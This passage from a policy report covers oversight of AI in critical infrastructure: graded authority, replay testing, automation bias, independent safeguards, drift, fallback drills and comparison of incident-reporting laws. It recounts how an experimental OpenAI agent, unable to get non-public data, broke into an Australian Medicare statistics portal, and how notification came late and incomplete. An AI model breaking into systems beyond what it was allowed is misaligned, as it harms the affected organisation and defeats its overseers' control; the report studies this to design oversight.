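| Advising | Inform or recommend; a person decides and acts | Ranking alarms | Results on past cases, including rare and severe ones, and a period of running alongside the old method |
| Acting after approval | Prepare an action that takes effect only when a person approves it | Proposing relay settings | The evidence for advising, plus proof that nothing proceeds without approval and a measured share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
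| Acting alone | Act without waiting for anyone | Opening work orders | The evidence for approval, plus a long record of proposals, limits enforced outside the AI and a tested way to stop or undo its actions in time |

Authority applies to individual actions rather than to a whole system. The maintenance agent can already open work orders on its own but needs approval to change relay settings. An unnecessary work order wastes only an afternoon, so the utility could reasonably accept a shorter record for that action than the table suggests.

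In 2022, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted a similar scale, from Level 1, where people make the decisions, to Level 4, where machines make them with full autonomy. According to Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022), the NRC suggested in the draft that higher levels might need closer scrutiny.

Most known uses of AI in electricity control rooms are advisory. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes tools that give staff recommendations during critical moments. Some industrial plants have gone further. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026) describes a Honeywell assistant that predicted possible alarm incidents up to 10 minutes ahead at a Texas refinery. In a later pilot at a petrochemical plant in Ruwais, United Arab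 Emirates, an AI agent corrected abnormal situations with minimal oversight.

Ford, who writes for Honeywell, argues that operators should raise an AI's authority in steps, with each step supplying evidence for the next. The rule is sensible, but he gives no count of wrong predictions or wrong corrections. The plant's owner, Borouge, estimated that the technology could raise efficiency by up to 20% and cut downtime by 20%, according to Process Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations*, which reproduces a company press release. A regulator deciding whether to allow such an agent in a power station would instead need to know how often it acted, how often it was wrong, and how many abnormal situations it missed.

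The record should also count the AI's proposals as they were before anyone corrected them. If the AI proposed ten bad relay settings last year and an engineer fixed them, the relays would still have worked, and a report on the relays alone would make the AI look ready to act without the engineer.

### A fixed limit for generative AI

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) instead proposes that some AI systems never be allowed to act alone, however well they perform. The briefing was published through the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body that writes standards for industrial control, but does not represent ISA's official position. It draws on research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, and a working group that included staff from ABB, Honeywell, Schneider Electric and other equipment makers.

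The briefing's "bright line" is that generative AI must not act alone in the most critical systems, such as high-impact grid systems and safety-related systems in nuclear plants. It may advise a person, called the "command broker", who decides. In practice, the same rule applies to medium-impact systems, where generative AI may recommend specific actions but a person must choose. In low-impact systems, generative AI may take limited actions alone. Other machine learning, such as a model that adjusts water flow from sensor readings, may act alone at every level.

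In the 1990s, engineers who wanted to replace analogue circuits in nuclear plants with software found that some programs were too large to verify mathematically. Some put the upper limit at 20,000 lines of code. According to the briefing, engineers can still test many machine-learning systems well enough because these are deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output. Generative models are treated differently because they may give a different response each time.

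Fixed limits on an AI system's authority also help operators resist gradual pressure to extend it. In the briefing's fictional story, control-room staff come to depend on helpful AI tools and eventually let them operate circuit breakers, because the tools have proved faster and less prone to error. No single decision is reckless. Lee reports that boards, executives and investors are pushing industrial companies to adopt AI, which puts pressure on testing time. Engineers who want to resist can cite a rule more easily than a personal doubt.

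But a deterministic model can still be inaccurate. A forecasting model may consistently forecast too low on cold evenings, and a model that keeps learning from new data may no longer be the one that engineers tested. A fictional case in the briefing counts against its own bright line. An employee sets the load limit for a vehicle-charging station on the advice of an AI assistant, which relies on a machine-learning forecast. The forecast is wrong, and the local power line overloads and disconnects. The bright line would have allowed all of this, because a person made the decision and the faulty forecast came from the favoured kind of AI. The briefing suggests an automatic comparison with live grid data as a remedy.

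A second weakness is that the categories may not last. ISA's official position paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, makes no such distinction. It describes robots that use models derived from generative AI, and new designs that combine machine learning with older rule-based methods. A regulator would have trouble assigning these to either category. If updating the rule took as long as the grid's virtualization changes, the outdated rule could ban safe products and permit dangerous ones for years.

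ISA's paper also supports some caution, however, because it describes the technology as immature, with no well-established way to assure its safety. A baseline could keep a fixed limit but base it on the action, barring any kind of AI from taking an action that could cause serious harm before staff could undo it, unless a simple, separately tested device limits the result. This rule would prevent the maintenance agent from loading relay settings, and it would also apply to future products with unfamiliar designs. Thapa and colleagues call a similar arrangement "bounded deployment".

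### Testing before use

CISA advises operators to try the AI first on test equipment, then on more realistic equipment that is not running the service, and only then in live operation. The utility could test the alarm assistant by replaying alarms from past storms and checking where it ranks each urgent one. It should replay every storm several times, because the ranking may vary between runs. Engineers would also have to invent some cases, since five years of records may not include a transformer fire.

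The utility would then run the assistant alongside the old method. Staff would keep working from the unranked list while the assistant ranked the same alarms on a screen they did not use, and engineers would compare the two methods afterwards. This would test the assistant under current conditions at almost no risk.

The trial is also a slow way to gather evidence about urgent alarms. If the control room receives 500 alarms a day and only one is urgent, a three-month trial would include about 90 urgent alarms. An assistant that misplaces 1% of urgent alarms would still have a 40% chance of misplacing none of them. A trial without mistakes is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is reliable, and the utility also needs to test it on the replayed storms.

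### How many alarms the assistant would miss

The same assumptions, which are illustrative and do not come from a real control room, give a rough estimate of the harm. If there is one urgent alarm a day and the assistant ranks 1% of them so low that staff would reach them too late, that makes 3.65 late responses out of 365 alarms a year.

Now suppose a second employee regularly scans the unranked list and catches 80% of these mistakes. The expected number of missed alarms is the number of urgent alarms, times the share the assistant misplaces, times the share the employee fails to catch:

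365 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.73 a year, or about one every 16 months.

The answer depends heavily on conditions that an annual average doesn't show. In the table's last row, 100 of the 365 urgent alarms arrive during storms, when the assistant misplaces 5% of them and the busy employee catches only 30% of its mistakes. The original assumptions apply to the other 265.

| Case | Missed a year without a human check | Missed a year with the check |
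|---|---|---|
| Check catches 80% | 3.65 | 0.73 |
| Check catches 40% | 3.65 | 2.19 |
| Storms weaken both assistant and check | 7.65 | 4.03 |

Storms account for 3.5 of the 4.03 missed alarms in the last row, so a test in calm weather would not have revealed most of the problem. The employee helps least when the assistant performs worst, because the same flood of alarms overwhelms both.

The utility would need to measure how many urgent alarms staff overlook without the assistant before rejecting it on these figures. If staff overlook 2%, they already miss 7.3 a year, and the assistant with its human check would be an improvement even in the stormy case.

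CISA asks operators to compare false positives with the number of real events. If the assistant also marks 1% of the 182,135 harmless alarms as urgent, it produces about 1,821 false warnings a year alongside 361 correct ones. Only one in six alarms at the top of the list would then be urgent, and staff might learn to ignore the list.

### When human approval is a formality

The 80% catch rate was an assumption, and experiments suggest it may be too high. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though reliable instruments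 contradicted it.

Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

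Neither experiment took place in a control room, and the radiologists' diagnoses had no real consequences. A relay engineer can also check a setting by recalculating it, whereas judging a scan involves more interpretation. The studies are still good reason not to assume that a qualified person will catch most errors. They also suggest that hiring more experienced reviewers would help but would not solve the problem.

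Practice with failures is more promising. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had received wrong advice during training checked later advice more thoroughly. The sample was small, but an operator can copy the method with little effort by planting known errors among real proposals and blocking those errors from reaching equipment. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch can replace the assumed 80% in the calculation.

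Human approval makes an AI system safer when the reviewer has enough time, can consult information the AI did not use, and can refuse without trouble. An engineer who approves 40 relay settings in six minutes does not have enough time. A full check might take three minutes per setting, or two hours for the batch, which the utility may not have.

Sampling could help, though it works much better against systematic faults than isolated ones. In the fictional relay case, all 40 settings contained the same mistake, so a full check of any one of them would have exposed it. The engineer would have had to use the relay manufacturer's manual, since the supplier's database was the source of the error. If only one of the 40 settings were wrong, a full check of ten chosen at random would find it 25% of the time.

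An explanation from the AI is not independent information. The alarm assistant's claim that a crew was testing the transformer's sensor would reassure staff because it sounded reasonable. CISA recommends tools that make AI decisions easier to understand, but considers it an open question whether these tools are good enough for operational technology (OT).

### Protection that does not depend on the AI

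Because both the AI and its reviewer can fail, a baseline for dangerous equipment should require another safeguard that shares as little as possible with either. Engineers have long done this with complicated software. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* describes how they surrounded the control devices in some very high-impact systems with a simpler logic device that they could test completely. The simpler device enforced limits, and the complicated software could operate freely within them.

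For the alarm assistant, an equivalent would be a separate panel for the most dangerous types of alarm. For example, a fixed rule would send an alarm to the panel whenever a transformer's temperature exceeded a set limit, however the assistant ranked it. If the panel showed 300 of the year's 365 urgent alarms, only 65 would depend on the assistant. At a 1% error rate, it would misplace 0.65 of those a year, slightly fewer than the 0.73 that remained after the employee's check in calm conditions. Unlike that check, the panel would not be affected by fatigue during a storm.

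The panel needs its own connection to the sensor, because if it received readings through the assistant's software, one fault could silence both. The panel covers only dangers that engineers foresaw, so the assistant is still useful for spotting unusual combinations of alarms. The panel's list has to stay short, or staff will again face too many alarms, this time on a second screen.

### Drift and model updates

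An AI system that passes every test can still become less accurate. The forecasting model is the easiest of the utility's systems to monitor, because planners learn the true demand a day later. They need to look at the direction of the errors as well as their size.

Suppose evening demand peaks at about 1,000 megawatts, the forecast is typically wrong by 30 megawatts in either direction, and drift adds an underestimate of 5 megawatts each month. In the fourth month, the forecast would be 15 to 20 megawatts too low on average. Nobody would notice that on a single evening. Over 30 evenings, the ordinary errors would largely cancel out, averaging roughly 5 or 6 megawatts if they were independent, so the drift would be visible. Planners should examine cold evenings separately, because accuracy matters most then and a good average in mild weather could hide a growing error.

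The safety requirements should include a threshold for going back to a non-AI system. The utility might decide in advance that planners will return to their older forecasting method if the average error exceeds 15 megawatts for a month. The alarm assistant's errors are harder to measure because, unlike a forecast, its output can't be checked against an actual result the next day. An engineer would have to review a sample of old alarms each month and judge which had been urgent, a process that takes time and leaves room for disagreement.

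A model update can change a system's answers with less warning than drift does. If the operator repeats its tests on a new version and the answers differ much from the old version's, a baseline could require the operator to run both versions side by side before switching. The operator should also add new test cases each year, because a supplier that knows the tests could tune the product to pass them.

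Other safety regulators have dealt with changing software for longer.

| Field | How the US regulator handles a change after approval |
|---|---|
| Medical devices | The manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes and how it will test them. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, changes within it need no new application |
| Aviation | Approval covers a particular version of the software. The developer must work out what a change affects and repeat the relevant checks, with the strictest checks where failure could be catastrophic |
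| Nuclear power | The plant's owner evaluates a change against fixed criteria, such as whether it more than minimally increases the likelihood of an accident. If it meets any of them, the owner needs the NRC's approval first |

The medical approach is the best fit for AI that is updated frequently. The maintenance agent's supplier could declare in advance that it will update the relay database and retrain the model, and specify the tests each new version must pass. Giving the agent permission to load settings would fall outside the plan and need a new decision. But the FDA has specialists to review such plans, whereas a state utility regulator may have none. A medical device's manufacturer also usually controls its model, while the alarm assistant's supplier rents one from another company and may not know what will change.

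Nuclear regulators are still adapting their approach to AI. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an NRC review issued in October 2024 found that the agency's guidance on safety-related software was adequate for AI but might need supplementing. The NRC discussed regulatory and technical questions at a public workshop in September 2026.

### Practising with the AI switched off

Every threshold and emergency stop depends on staff being able to run the service without the AI. CISA advises operators to make sure that AI-enabled processes can revert to traditional automation or manual work. Operators may need this fallback even without a technical fault. Lee warns that an AI product could disappear overnight if its supplier failed in a market downturn, and asks whether operators could continue manually or with older systems.

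A written fallback plan can become unworkable without anyone noticing, as engineers retire, the licence for the older software lapses, and new staff arrive who have never worked from an unranked list. Staffing cuts are another danger. The control platform that Honeywell demonstrated at Ruwais can widen each operator's responsibilities, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International*. An operator who manages the larger area comfortably with the AI running may be unable to manage it manually.

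A baseline could therefore require regular drills with a measurable result. For the alarm assistant, the utility could replay a severe storm in a simulator with the usual number of staff on duty. It could switch the assistant off halfway through, so that staff have to take over a list the assistant has already rearranged. If an overheating transformer can run for 20 minutes before damage begins, staff would pass by finding the warning and acting on it within that time.

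Drills take people away from other work, and running them on live equipment could cause the outage they are meant to prevent. A small water company without a simulator could use recorded alarms and a printed plan of its network. Drill frequency could depend on the impact category, perhaps every three months for a system that advises on medium-impact equipment and once a year for a low-impact one. After a failed drill, the utility would have to retrain staff, restore the older tools or put more people on the shift. Until it passed a repeat drill, it should not give the AI more authority.

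## Incident reporting

If the fictional utility discovers the maintenance agent's forty wrong relay settings, it can correct them within a day. But the mistake came from the supplier's database, so any other utility that buys the agent may have the same wrong settings and won't know unless someone warns it. Neither the utility nor the supplier has much reason to disclose the problem unless a rule requires it.

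A reportable incident is an event that meets the legal threshold for notifying an authority. Lawmakers wrote many current thresholds with hackers in mind, so a blackout caused by an AI system may not meet them.

### The parts of a reporting rule

Lawmakers must first decide who has to report an incident. In a blackout involving an AI agent, for example, the utility sees the outage, the supplier holds the agent's logs, and the model developer may be the only company that knows the model changed the night before. A report from the utility alone may leave out the cause. If all three must report, the authority has to recognise that the reports describe the same event.

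The threshold for reporting an incident can depend on its cause, such as an attack, or its effect, such as the number of customers without power. The effect is usually obvious within minutes, but the cause may take weeks to establish.

The deadline also needs a starting point. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* describes a water utility where someone notices a control system communicating with the outside world. The cause could be a misconfigured device, a curious researcher or an attack. Under CIRCIA, the American reporting law, the utility's 72 hours would begin once it had a reasonable, factual basis for believing that a reportable incident had occurred, even if it was still investigating. If the deadline ran from the end of the investigation, a slower investigation would allow a later report.

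A short reporting deadline gives other operators an earlier warning, but the first account is more likely to be wrong. Many rules therefore require a brief notice first and a fuller report later.

The required contents of incident reports also vary. According to *Everyone Needs AIR* (Vidal, Moradpoor and Maglaras, 2025), the power grid's current reporting standard, CIP-008-6, requires the effect on operations, the method of attack and the depth of the intrusion. This list is short enough to complete during an emergency, but the last two items apply only to attacks.

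Lawmakers must decide who receives incident reports and how recipients may use them. A company that expects a fine will consult its lawyers before writing a report, so many laws promise confidentiality or limit the use of reports as evidence.

### Five rules compared

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Time limits | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-008-6 | Grid operators with high- or medium-impact systems, to the industry's information-sharing centre and CISA | A malicious or suspicious event that compromises or disrupts protected systems, or an attempt to do so | One hour after deciding that an incident is reportable; end of the next day for an attempt; updates within seven days | The centre is separate from NERC's enforcement staff |
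| CIRCIA, as proposed | Covered infrastructure companies, to CISA | A substantial incident that jeopardises information or computer systems "without lawful authority" | 72 hours after a reasonable belief; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Limits on using the report in court or as the sole basis for enforcement |
| NIS2 | Operators and digital companies in listed sectors, to a national response team or authority | An event that compromises data or digital services and causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report a month after the notification | Notifying does not in itself increase liability |
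| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, to their supervisor | A major technology incident, judged by factors such as clients affected, downtime and cost | Four hours after classing it as major and within 24 hours of awareness; further reports after 72 hours and a month | Supervisors must keep reports confidential |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk AI, to a national market authority | A serious incident, as defined below | 15 days; 10 days for a death; two days for critical infrastructure | Authorities must keep business secrets confidential |

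Article 73 is the only one of the five written for AI. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) quotes the act's definition of a serious incident. The definition covers a malfunction, whether or not an attacker caused it, that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

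The word "irreversible" could exclude most blackouts. A utility that restores power after five hours could argue that the disruption was serious but reversible, and that the two-day limit therefore does not apply. The supplier might still have to report within 15 days if the blackout seriously damaged property, or within 10 days if someone died. When the two-day limit applies, it starts when the supplier or, where applicable, the operator becomes aware of the incident. A utility that waits a day to tell its supplier could therefore use up half of the supplier's time to report.

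Under Article 73, suppliers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law need to report only breaches of fundamental-rights duties. This spares companies from reporting the same outage twice, but it could leave the AI authority without information on failures in the sectors where they matter most. For example, a cybersecurity authority might record an outage as "human error" without asking which AI model proposed the setting involved. Requiring the other authority to record the AI product and version and pass them to the AI authority would reduce this problem.

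### CIRCIA's delay and the objections to it

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 and left the details to CISA. Two years later, CISA published a proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). At that time, the law firm Venable (2024) expected a final rule by about October 2025. CISA missed that date and a later target of September 2026.

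CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk (2026), and the reporting duties were not in force. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The government has not published the final text, so the thresholds described here come from the statute and the 2024 proposal and could change.

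CISA estimated that the proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* states that CISA expected more than 200,000 reports and a cost of over $2.6 billion by 2033. That is roughly $13,000 per report, or $8,000 per organisation. Both averages are crude because the total includes the government's costs and the time companies spend learning the rule and keeping records.

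Law firms that advise affected companies have criticised the proposal. Morrison Foerster's *CISA's Very Broad Proposed Rule for "Critical Infrastructure" Entities* (2024) objects that it covers any cyber incident that disrupts business. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* (2024) complains that it adds a reporting duty without harmonising existing federal ones, and notes that CISA could compel information from companies it suspects of failing to report. Scope, deadlines and duplicate reports were still in dispute when the White House review began, according to Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

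The objection about duplication is stronger. A utility dealing with an intruder might have to notify NERC's information-sharing centre within an hour, the Department of Energy on a separate form and CISA within three days. The proposal would excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it had reported the incident to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. How much that helps depends on how many agencies sign such agreements. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Cairncross, then the national cyber director, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements.

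The objection to the number of companies covered is weaker. CISA's figures imply less than one report per organisation by 2033, so a typical company would seldom have to file anything. Its main burden would be working out, while the facts of an incident were still unclear, whether it had to file a report.

### How FERC widened the grid's rule

The electric grid used to have a narrow threshold for reporting. Under the previous version of CIP-008, operators had to report an incident only if it had compromised or disrupted a task needed for reliability, such as balancing supply and demand. An intruder could explore a control centre's network for months, and the operator would not have to report it as long as everything kept working.

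NERC counted no reports for 2016, after several years with almost none. That year, the Department of Energy received four reports of actual or suspected cyberattacks on its own form, and a federal response team for industrial systems handled 59 incidents in the energy sector. The comparison is imperfect because the energy sector includes oil and gas, and NERC's count may have been accurate under its own definition. NERC cautioned that a year without reports did not prove that the risk was low.

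In July 2018, FERC's Order No. 848 directed NERC to expand incident reporting to cover actual and attempted compromises of an operator's protected network boundary and of the systems that control or monitor access to it. NERC had suggested collecting the information through a data request, but FERC wanted an enforceable standard. The revised standard, CIP-008-6, took effect in January 2021.

CIP-008-6 lets each operator write its own criteria for what counts as an "attempt". Some freedom is necessary, since automated programs probe internet-connected computers all day and nobody wants a report on each probe. But an operator can also write criteria that almost nothing meets. NERC later began Project 2022-05 to consider minimum criteria for attempts. Words such as "malfunction" would create the same problem in a baseline for AI, which could avoid some of it by giving examples that always count.

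### Failures with no intruder

Security specialists usually define an incident as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality fails when someone reads information they should not see, integrity when someone improperly alters information, and availability when people need a system and it doesn't work.

When the utility's alarm assistant hides the transformer warning behind a false explanation during the storm, there is no incident under the usual definition until the transformer fails, and perhaps not even then. Nobody has stolen data or altered the sensor's reading, the server is running, and the assistant answers every query. The forecasting model's drift is even harder to fit under that definition, because the model works exactly as its planners built it.

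A regulator could interpret "integrity" broadly enough to include the accuracy of an AI system's answers. This interpretation is hard to apply under CIRCIA, because the threat to a system must arise "without lawful authority", and the utility authorized the assistant to rank alarms. CIP-008-6 requires a malicious or suspicious event. The interpretation fits NIS2 more easily, because an accidental event can compromise a service, and DORA also covers unplanned technical failures.

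CISA's voluntary reporting form also focuses on attacks. MeriTalk reports that the version published on 9 November 2026 asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and uses a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. These questions help CISA connect attacks by the same group, but none of the categories covers AI hallucinations.

The threshold could cover any AI output that contributed to serious harm or to the loss of an essential service, whatever caused the output. The utility would then report the failed transformer even while it was still investigating whether someone had tampered with a manual. Simply deleting the reference to an attacker would go too far, because every wrong forecast would then be an incident.

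### Proposed definitions and forms

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate containment, investigate the model and require security improvements from all relevant developers.

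For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a non-specialist find and exploit software flaws. If a non-specialist then used the model to break into a test server, the developer would have to report the break-in even if nobody was harmed. Ortega, of Apollo Research, limits the proposal to the most extreme threats from advanced models already in public use, so it would not cover a small model inside a relay.

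Requiring reports of evidence that weakens a safety case could still work for the utility. Suppose its safety case for the maintenance agent claims that an engineer properly checks every relay setting. If an auditor found that engineers spend nine seconds on each one, that finding would weaken the claim, and the utility would have to report it before any blackout occurred. But a company could write vague claims that little evidence would contradict, so someone independent would have to approve the claims first.

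Agarwal and Nene start from the data that investigators need. As of September 2024, the AI Incident Database had recorded 759 incidents and the AIAAIC Repository had recorded 1,009. Neither public collection had fields for an application's version or for an incident's severity or causes, so they would be little help in finding a fault that several companies share. The definitions of an incident were also loose. AIAAIC included smog from gas turbines at an AI company's data centre, although no AI system had caused it.

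Agarwal and Nene propose a 30-field form and incident categories for digital infrastructure. The categories include faulty AI decisions, missed maintenance alerts and human oversight errors, so they can describe failures that involve no intruder. But the lowest severity level is a minor interruption or brief slowdown, so a dangerous error that staff caught in time would have no obvious place on the scale.

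Vidal and colleagues designed their form for use during an industrial incident. Its 25 fields include effects on safety and the environment, the actions taken at the plant, and the estimated time until the plant is safe again. They tested the form by comparing it with existing standards and applying it to the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, in which attackers opened 30 circuit breakers and cut power to about 225,000 customers. This is a reasonable check that the fields cover one well-documented attack, but it does not show that exhausted staff could complete the form during an incident.

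Vidal and colleagues' reporting form includes the attack vector but not the model version, while Agarwal and Nene's includes the version but not the time until the plant is safe. Neither form has a field for what the AI had permission to do or how carefully a person reviewed its proposal. A regulator could combine the two and add those fields, but the result would have at least 55 questions, too many to answer during a blackout. The first notice could be limited to the service affected, the AI product and version, whether it is still running, and whether other operators may have the same problem.

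### Near misses in nuclear power and aviation

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Ortega points out that reporting rules in sectors such as nuclear power and aviation include near misses or early signs of harm. Two accidents from the 1970s show why the rules include them.

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Misleading instruments led the control-room staff to cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that staff at other plants could make the same mistake, but the warning never reached the staff at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, a similar valve stuck open there, the staff cut back the cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

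Aviation had a similar failure in 1974. A United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction for approaching Dulles Airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plants to report conditions that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system at the time. Plants generally have 60 days to submit the written report, but emergencies require a telephone call within an hour. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person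 reports it within 10 days, but the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

These cases are persuasive because the same error happened twice. But they were chosen in hindsight, which leaves out the thousands of reports that prevented nothing. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft, training and radar contributed too, so the reporting system's share of the improvement is unknown.

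Near misses can be harder to notice with AI than in aviation. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it, but an engineer who approves a bad relay setting in nine seconds may never find out. Near-miss reporting for AI would therefore work best alongside planted errors, repeated tests and drills that reveal mistakes. A utility's incentive to report also differs from a pilot's, because a report could expose the utility to customer lawsuits as well as a regulator's fine.

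### The Medicare portal incident

An incident in Australia in June 2026 shows how a reporting rule can fail even when the facts are fairly simple. OpenAI had asked an internal agent a research question about public spending on medicines. The model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

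| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am (18 June in the US) | The agent fails to get non-public data from one health agency, then breaks into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after a review of past training and evaluation |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia set up for security tips from the public |
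| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff see the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw in its portal |

The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

None of the five rules would have required OpenAI to report the breach, even if the portal had been in a country and sector they covered. CIP-008-6, CIRCIA and NIS2 mainly place the duty on the organisation whose systems or services an incident affects. In this case that was Services Australia, which did not know about the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).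 Article 73 applies to high-risk products on the market, and this was an internal model looking up statistics. Ortega's proposal would not have applied either, because it covers models only after their public release.

If a law had instead required the model developer to report within 72 hours of learning of the breach, OpenAI would have had until about 15 August, 26 days before it sent the email. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, 84 days passed between the first access and the email. About 55 of those had passed by the time OpenAI documented the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened those 55 days, but better monitoring might have. OpenAI says it has since increased its monitoring during training.

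On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting model misbehaviour along with six reports, none of which appeared to cover the Australian breach. Tom's Hardware explains that incidents affecting another organisation go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication is sensible while a flaw remains open, but the organisation that has the flaw should still be warned privately without delay.

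The first notice was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. It later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Based on that statement, IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists credentials among the items the model retrieved. A rule requiring updates would deal with such corrections, while punishing every early mistake would encourage companies to wait until they were certain.

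OpenAI now favours earlier notice. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon also supported mandatory reporting. A representative of the rival developer Anthropic said his company would have notified the government within days or sooner. Both companies were speaking to politicians who were considering new rules for them, so neither had much reason to argue for delay.

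In October the parliamentary inquiry proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The published wording, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is weaker because it only advises the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty and sets no start date.

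The Australian wording includes cyber incidents and "misaligned behaviour", meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions. That would cover an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers, which the older rules leave to the victim to report. It might not cover the maintenance agent, which followed its instructions and used a bad database.

### Applying the deadlines to the utility's agent

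In the forty-relay example, a fault occurs at 6 pm on a Monday, and the wrong settings turn a small outage into a large blackout. Engineers trace the settings to the maintenance agent at 10 am on Wednesday. The table shows what would apply if every law were in force and covered the utility's location, and if the agent counted as high-risk in Europe.

| Rule | If the supplier's database contained a mistake | If an attacker had altered the database |
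|---|---|---|
| CIP-008-6 | No report | One hour after the utility decides that it was a reportable attack |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Probably no report | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an attack occurred |
| NIS2 | Probably an early warning by 10 am on Thursday and a notification by 10 am on Saturday | The same |
| DORA | Not applicable; a bank with a comparable major failure would have until 10 am on Thursday at the latest | The same |
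| AI Act, Article 73 | Two days if the disruption is serious and irreversible; otherwise up to 15 days, or no report | The same |

Customers would have the same blackout in both columns, and other utilities would need the same warning. Under the two American rules, the warning would come only after the utility established that someone had attacked it. If that took three weeks, another utility could load the same settings in the meantime.

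The European deadlines also depend on when the utility "becomes aware" of the incident. An authority could argue that this happened on Monday evening, when the power went out. The early warning would then be due at 6 pm on Tuesday, 16 hours before anyone knew that the agent was involved. That is acceptable if the warning only has to describe a large outage of unknown cause, but it would be unreasonable to require the model version by then.

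If an AI agent proposed a bad relay setting that caused a blackout, American authorities would probably still hear about the blackout. The Department of Energy requires a report when more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or longer, and NERC collects data on relays that operate incorrectly, with "incorrect settings" as one of the causes. Regulators could learn about the bad setting from those reports without learning that an AI agent had proposed it. Adding a question about AI to the existing forms would cost less than creating another report, and would give regulators a count of such failures for the first time.

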